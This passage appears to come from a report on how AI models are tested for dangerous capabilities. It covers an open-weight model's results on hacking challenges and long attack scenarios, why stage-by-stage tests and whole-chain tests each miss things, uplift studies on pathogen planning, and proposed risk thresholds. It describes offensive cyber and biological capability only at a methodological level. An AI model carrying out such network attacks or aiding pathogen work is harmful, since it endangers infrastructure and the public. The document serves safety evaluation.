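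Reflection also ran 50 of Irregular's challenges itself, 40 on single skills and ten on long scenarios. Beam could use up to 1,000 commands on each. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and roughly half of the 21 medium ones, but left most of the long scenarios unsolved. The model issued commands and received the results through software called a harness, which was not designed for hacking. Reflection thought a better harness could raise the scores materially, but doubted the harness explained the failures on long scenarios.

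Reflection has an interest in a reassuring result. Irregular's own test supports the same conclusion, but the two tests are not fully independent, because Irregular supplied the challenges for both. The result also applies only to Beam. In the same period, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs, so stronger models can already complete long attacks on office networks.

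Even exact scores for every stage would not determine how often a model completes the whole chain. Suppose there are 100 versions of a target, each with three stages, and a model succeeds at each stage on 50 of them. It could complete the chain on 50 versions, if it succeeds on the same 50 at every stage, or on none, if it fails at least one stage on every version. Any number in between is also possible.

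### What chained tests hide

If a model fails early in an end-to-end test, as Claude Mythos Preview initially did on the AI Security Institute's Cooling Tower range, the test doesn't measure how well it can do the later stages.

Repeating a test of the whole attack adds evidence about its later stages only slowly. If a model has a 20 percent chance of completing each stage, it reaches the third stage in 4 percent of its runs. To see it attempt that stage 30 times, researchers would need about 750 runs from the first stage, compared with 30 if they started the model at the third.

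An end-to-end test can also miss the eightfold increase that separate tests understate. Ten attempts would all fail about 92 percent of the time at a success rate of 0.008, and about 52 percent of the time at 0.064. A developer who ran ten attempts on each version of a model could easily see no successes with either and conclude that nothing had changed, although three short stage tests might have shown improvement at every stage.

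Studies with people have the same difficulty when nearly everyone fails. Reflection asked two groups of ten people to write plans for hypothetical laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen, one group using Beam and the other using Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Individual parts of the plan made up 80 percent of the score, and how far the plan got through the sequence made up the other 20 percent. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 accounted for most of that difference. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores are consistent with this, but 20 people are too few to rule out help that would matter to a small number of users.

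### Whole-chain analysis of biological risk

Some people who doubt the stronger claims about the danger also argue for examining the complete chain. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) recommended "whole-chain risk analysis" partly because they thought claims about AI and biological weapons had gone beyond the evidence. A biological attack has to go from intention through design, production and testing to release, and studies at the time mostly measured whether AI helped with the early part. Even if it did, physical obstacles in the later stages could keep the overall risk low.

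Peppin and colleagues listed four studies in which people used language models to plan biological attacks. Only three compared AI with the internet alone, and the same outside company took part in all three. Peppin and colleagues found no study that connected better access to information with success at later stages. They also noted that AI researchers rarely cited the established literature on managing biological risks.

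Their conclusion that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk concerned the models of 2024 and is now out of date. The gap they identified is only partly closed. In 2026 researchers reported a large benefit from AI on biology problems solved at a computer, but a separate laboratory trial found no clear benefit for physical work. Nobody has published a study in which the same people had to carry out their own plan in the laboratory, so the connection between planning and laboratory work remains unmeasured.

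Peppin and colleagues also considered whether AI coding tools could help someone misdirect an automated laboratory. Of the threats they reviewed, this is the closest to a compound attack. Other writers had raised the possibility, but as of December 2024 Peppin and colleagues knew of no public experiments on it. They warned against dismissing AI's potential to increase biological risk, and did not treat the lack of experiments as proof of safety.

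Pannu and colleagues argue for testing capabilities instead of particular pathogens or threat scenarios. Biosecurity experts have long complained that official lists of pathogens are inflexible and can give a false sense of security. An expert panel of the US National Academies concluded that it is futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. A list of combined attacks could have the same faults, since developers might test the scenarios on the list and overlook others.

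This is a good objection to treating a list of scenarios as complete, but it is weaker against using a few scenarios to check whether important tests are missing. Deciding which capabilities to test already requires some idea of how they could lead to harm. Pannu and colleagues themselves want evaluators to start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic or a similar outbreak in animals or plants. That priority is reasonable for biology, but applied to every domain, it would leave most of the attacks in the table untested, because they caused much less harm.

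### Objections to joint tests

One practical objection to joint tests is the number of possible combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes five levels of attacker and four groups of targets, which make 20 pairs even before methods of attack are counted. The researchers narrowed these to nine scenarios, two of which involve moving from IT to OT at an infrastructure site. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed those they considered unrealistic. This makes the work manageable, but it also tends to exclude the rare cross-domain attacks that a joint test would be meant to examine.

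Attacks that have never happened are also hard to quantify. The general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with an estimate of the risk without AI, then estimates how much AI increases it. If nobody currently attempts an attack, the starting estimate is zero, and multiplying it cannot capture the new risk. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a different approach for entirely new threats.

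Another problem is that even an exercise on paper takes a lot of expert time. The cyber modellers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give up to 50 estimates for a single scenario, with reasons and a range of uncertainty, over at least two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, including both infrastructure ones, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

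The figures could also look more precise than they are. If the true chance of success at each of three stages could be half or double an estimate of 0.2, the chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.064. The modellers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and present them as a way for experts to find out where they disagree. For the infrastructure scenarios, the researchers also based their estimates of AI's effect on two general hacking benchmarks, so someone had to guess what success at those tasks implies about industrial sabotage.

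Joint tests could also create dangerous material. Pannu and colleagues note that checking whether a biological design works requires making it, which risks accidents. They add that the US government has asked for harmless substitutes. They also suggest a secure private system for developers and governments to share biological tests that some companies now keep secret. This would spare evaluators duplicate work, but it would put the most sensitive tests in one place.

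These objections apply most strongly to testing every combination, or to treating a calculated probability as a safety limit. They apply less to a small number of tests that replace the dangerous tasks with harmless ones, although such tests would provide less evidence about real attacks.

### Scenarios, thresholds and paired tests

Researchers have proposed several remedies short of testing everything together. The easiest is to give the teams a shared scenario or method. *FUSE* applies one procedure to different domains, so the results are easier to compare. In its first version, the chemical and biological part is complete, but the cyber part is only a limited check that the method can be transferred. The framework measures how far a model could help along a path to misuse, which its designers state is different from measuring actual harm. Comparable scores are useful, but they don't show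 whether a model can use what it achieved in one domain to do something in another.

A shared scenario would come closer to testing a combined attack if each team tested its own part and passed the result to the next. The cyber modellers suggest something similar within their own field. They modelled in detail how one criminal steals and sells login details, but only roughly estimated the damage when another criminal uses them, and they propose linking two complete models in future. Cyber specialists could do the same across domains by giving engineers a realistic description of the access an attacker would have, including its limits. The engineers could then judge how useful that access would be at a fictional plant.

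When each domain is tested separately, nobody is responsible for the combined result. Outcome-based thresholds address this by limiting expected harm, whichever domains the stages of an attack belong to. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting such limits with Bayesian networks, diagrams that connect uncertain quantities so that analysts can see how new evidence about one changes the others. A developer could enter its separate test results and see how they affect the estimated risk of the whole attack.

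A risk threshold can include harms that the tests don't measure directly. Reflection counts an attack on critical infrastructure that causes casualties as a severe cyber risk, but the challenges it describes test work on computers. These tests support the low rating for hacking skill but are much less direct evidence about physical harm. For simplicity, the nine cyber models measure only economic losses, not deaths.

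Rodriguez and colleagues offer a different way to combine results, based on the cost of an attack. They compare their collection of typical attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. If AI makes one stage cheaper, every attack that includes it becomes cheaper too. This avoids guessing probabilities. However, because the costs of stages are added rather than multiplied as probabilities are, a nearly impossible stage might look merely expensive.

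Pairing stage tests with end-to-end tests seems the most useful remedy, because each covers the other's main weakness. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* recommends single-stage tests for locating bottlenecks, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* favours open-ended tasks in which a model must link actions and make decisions with incomplete information. Irregular's evaluation of Beam used both single tasks and scenarios within one domain. Beam might have looked more dangerous than it was if tested only on the single tasks, and almost incapable if tested only on the scenarios.

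Evaluators could first test each stage of a combined attack separately and use the lowest reliable success rate as an upper limit for the whole chain. Specialists from the other domains would need to check that there is no way around that stage. If the limit was low enough for the harm in question, evaluators could stop there. Otherwise, they could run the whole chain on harmless substitutes and compare its success rate with the product of the stage success rates. A much lower rate would suggest that the model loses information or accumulates errors between stages, and a much higher one would suggest that the stage tests missed something the model could do.
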